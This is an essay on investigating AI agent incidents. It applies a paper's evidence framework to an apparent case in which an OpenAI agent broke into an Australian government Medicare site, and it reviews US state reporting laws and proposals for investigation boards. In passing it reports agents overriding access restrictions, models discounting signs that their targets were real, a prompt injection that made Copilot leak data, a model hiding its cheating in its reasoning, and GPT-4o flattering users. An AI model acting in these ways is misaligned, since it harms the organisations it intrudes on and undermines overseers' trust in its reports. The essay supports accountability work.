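System and contextual factors usually lead to a cognitive error, which then causes the harm. Two contextual factors in Anthropic's cases were the accidental internet connection and the false statement that the tests were simulated. The models made an error of understanding when they discounted the evidence that the targets were real. If training had rewarded them for finishing tasks regardless of obstacles, that would be a system factor, but investigators would need access to training records to show it.

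Public information is rarely enough to complete the chain. The paper applies its method to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that outside researchers had tricked into revealing confidential data. The published accounts could not show whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Similarly, in the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent may not have recognised that the data were off limits, or it may have recognised this and continued. A developer would probably fix these two problems differently.

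### What OpenAI should report and keep

The paper separates what belongs in an incident report from more sensitive material that a developer should keep and provide on request. The table below applies the paper's main items to the Medicare breach.

| Evidence | In the report or kept for investigators | What it could show about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and public documentation | Report | Whether OpenAI had tested this version for similar behaviour |
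| The agent's tools and what they allowed | Report | Whether the agent needed so much access for a research task |
| Redacted activity log | Report | The order in which it approached each site |
| Full instructions from OpenAI and from the person who set the task | Kept | Whether anyone had told it to respect access restrictions |
| Pages and error messages it received | Kept | Whether the sites had clearly refused it, or a page had misdirected it |
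| Reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task | Kept | Whether it had treated the restriction as a rule or as an obstacle |
| Records from filters and other components | Kept | Whether any automatic check had flagged the break-in in June |
| Training records and log of changes | Kept | Whether a recent change had made such behaviour more likely |
| State of the site before, during and after the visit | Kept | What the agent had copied or altered |

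The parts of OpenAI's email that Information Age quotes describe the flaw and what the agent reached, but not the model's version, instructions or tools. The details given were probably enough for Services Australia to repair the site, which was the urgent task, but they were not enough to explain the agent's behaviour.

Investigators would need to treat reasoning traces with care, because they would be the most tempting evidence. The paper cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, and an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. Before accepting a harmless-looking trace as evidence that a model concealed nothing, an investigator should therefore find out whether the developer had trained the model on its reasoning.

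Logs also have to be kept until someone asks for them. According to the paper, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Under a 30-day limit, the Medicare logs would have been deleted by 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI had documented the incident. OpenAI evidently kept its internal records for longer. The paper suggests keeping logs longer for agents doing riskier work, which should include any agent that a developer runs on the open internet without its usual safeguards.

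### When investigators should get access to the model

Logs show what an agent did, but to find out whether it would do the same again, an investigator needs to run the same version in the same conditions. The paper says that a severe incident could justify such a test and that developers should prepare for one. Investigators could work at the developer's offices or use a restricted connection with technical support. The paper also suggests joint testing, as when the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

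The Medicare breach would not meet a threshold based only on the damage done. But the model's ability to break into a government site is a better measure of the danger than the value of the statistics it found there. Giving investigators access would also place little burden on OpenAI if its own engineers ran tests the investigators designed, as Ford's staff helped to do for the NTSB.

Investigators with full access to the evidence may still be unable to determine the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company had every relevant record, but it could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

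### Which evidence would still exist

Digital forensics has an old rule that investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt it for AI by ranking nine kinds of evidence from shortest-lived to most durable. The table applies their ranking to the situation on 10 September, when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

| Evidence, from shortest-lived to most durable | Likely state after 83 days |
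|---|---|
| 1. Contents of the AI chips' memory | Gone, probably within moments |
| 2. Everything the model had in front of it at each step | Available only if OpenAI had logged it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool requests in transit | Available only if someone had captured them at the time |
| 4. Memory of the computers running the agent | Almost certainly gone |
| 5. Logs of the model's inputs and outputs | At least partly available, since OpenAI found the breach by reviewing past runs |
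| 6. Documents the agent could search | The live web pages may have changed |
| 7. Records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory | Probably available to OpenAI |
| 8. The model's weights | Available if OpenAI had kept that version |
| 9. Training data and development history | Probably available, but only to OpenAI |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that nobody can recover the short-lived evidence unless they arranged to record it in advance, while the durable evidence usually stays with the developer. The organisation harmed is therefore the least able to explain what happened. Services Australia did not know it needed to preserve anything until OpenAI wrote to it.

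The ranking leaves out an important source, the logs of an outside victim, because the paper's main example is an assistant that misbehaves inside the firm that deployed it. When an agent breaks into someone else's computer, the victim's logs can confirm or contradict the developer's account, as Volvo's data did for the speed of Uber's car. They can also be lost during repairs. Services Australia was already fixing and strengthening its systems on 14 September, before it had finished confirming the flaw. It was right to close the hole quickly, but staff should first have copied the server and its logs, the step that railway staff at Machynlleth missed.

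### What each party could conclude

The agent was not available to the public, so without OpenAI's help the Australian government did not have even black-box access to it. Services Australia could establish from its own logs which files had left the server and when. It would have struggled to prove that an AI agent rather than a person had taken them, and it could not have learned why.

With OpenAI's logs, the investigators would have had grey-box access. They could have reconstructed the agent's route, read its instructions and checked whether a web page had redirected it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend testing for this kind of attack, but also considering that a model may cause harm while working normally. By their standards, logs would support a medium-confidence finding about the agent's route, but not about the influence of its training.

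Only OpenAI had white-box access, so it could compare the model with earlier versions and look for training examples that had encouraged the behaviour. Its conclusions could therefore be the most detailed, but also the hardest for others to check. A government could most realistically start by demanding the logs. They would be enough to answer most of the questions in the Medicare case, and a cyber investigator could read much of them without specialist training in AI.

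### Why replay may fail

If investigators had the right model and its logs, they could try to replay the incident. A failed replay would not show that the logs were wrong, because the same agent can behave differently during a replay for several reasons.

The first obstacle to replaying an incident is randomness. An agent may make thousands of partly random word choices in one task, and a small early difference can send it to a different website. Developers can record the random seed, the number that determines those choices, but this helps only if the rest of the system is also identical. Otherwise, investigators must repeat the task many times. If an agent breaks in on one attempt in 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 replays will include no break-ins. Investigators would need about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

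Investigators can improve their chances of reproducing the model's behavior by starting partway through the incident. They could use the logs to give the model everything it had seen up to the moment when the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site refused it, then record what it does next over many runs. They could also change one detail at a time, such as the wording of the task or the refusal.

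The second problem is that the system may have changed. A developer may update or retire a model without notice, or change its standing instructions, its filters, or how it directs requests to different models. The risk may be greater with an internal agent, because developers produce many experimental versions and may have little reason to keep them all. Investigators need the version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose, or at least an early order to preserve the model.

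The agent's surroundings change as well. Services Australia has repaired its site, so a replay against the live version would fail even if the model behaved as before, and trying it would be reckless. Investigators would need a copy of the site as it was in June, on an isolated network, and Anthropic's incidents show why it is important to check the isolation. A copy could also distort the result. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that they were not. An agent that noticed it was visiting a replica might behave more recklessly or more carefully than it would on a real site.

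### What American state laws let officials demand

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California requires some AI developers to report safety incidents. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

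The law defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

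The Medicare breach probably fits none of them. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the published accounts describe an agent getting past a government website's protections, not deceiving OpenAI. Anthropic's four incidents would probably fall outside the definition too, if the company's finding of no concealment is right. A reporting law that doesn't cover break-ins at real organisations will collect few of the near misses that investigators could learn from.

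The reports need only contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. This is far less than *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect logs or test the model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which may deter a company from hiding an incident but does not provide an investigator. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so officials may learn that a company runs powerful agents internally, but not what a particular agent did.

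New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers less time to report. Under the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025, they must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, and an office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The duties start in January 2027. If a 72-hour deadline for the Medicare breach had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August instead of 10 September. But it would have reported to New York, and Services Australia would still have needed someone to pass on the news.

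Neither law creates a body like the NTSB. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer in substance, because an early draft quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asked for a root cause analysis of a serious incident, although the company itself would do the analysis.

### A new investigation body or a shared team of experts

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures of algorithms. Such a board could negotiate access with the few companies that build the most capable models, keep secure equipment for running them, and publish its findings without assigning blame. Services Australia sees only attacks on its own systems, but a board could compare OpenAI's agent with Anthropic's and examine whether similar training had produced similar behaviour.

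The United States tried something similar for cyber incidents. Its Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 and made up of officials and industry experts, published a harsh report on a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. But the board had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. A new AI board would need legal powers and protection from sudden dismissal, and legislation to provide them could take years.

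A shared team could start sooner. Cyber agencies already know how to secure a server and trace an intruder, privacy regulators can judge whether personal data leaked, and sector regulators understand what a system is for. The team would add people who can read an agent's logs, design a replay and question a developer's engineers. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems, the health regulator would still lead on the danger to patients, and the cyber agency on the intrusion. Australia's AI Safety Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute are well suited to host such teams.

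However, those institutes may have to investigate models they had tested themselves. If Australia's institute assessed a model as safe and the model then broke into a government system, the institute's staff would have an interest in finding that nobody could have predicted the break-in. A different agency should then lead the inquiry, with outside experts reviewing the institute's earlier tests. A shared team could also have no investigation to join. If an agent obtained no personal data and did little damage, as in the Australian incident, every regulator might reasonably decide that another body was responsible for investigating.

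Governments can fix that second problem by naming a default lead, and the national cyber agency is the best candidate for break-ins. A shared team under that agency is a better first step than a permanent board, because the Medicare investigators already had people who could examine the server but needed access to OpenAI's records and people who could interpret them. A permanent board would be worthwhile if agents from several developers kept causing similar incidents, since no single victim or regulator would be well placed to connect the incidents.

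Investigators would have needed legal powers as well as expertise to get OpenAI's records. Australia's planned law should let the lead agency, as soon as it learns of an incident, order a developer to preserve the agent's logs and the exact model version, and to provide the logs within days. The law could make compliance a condition of selling AI services in Australia, because a foreign company that would otherwise ignore the order may still want Australian customers.
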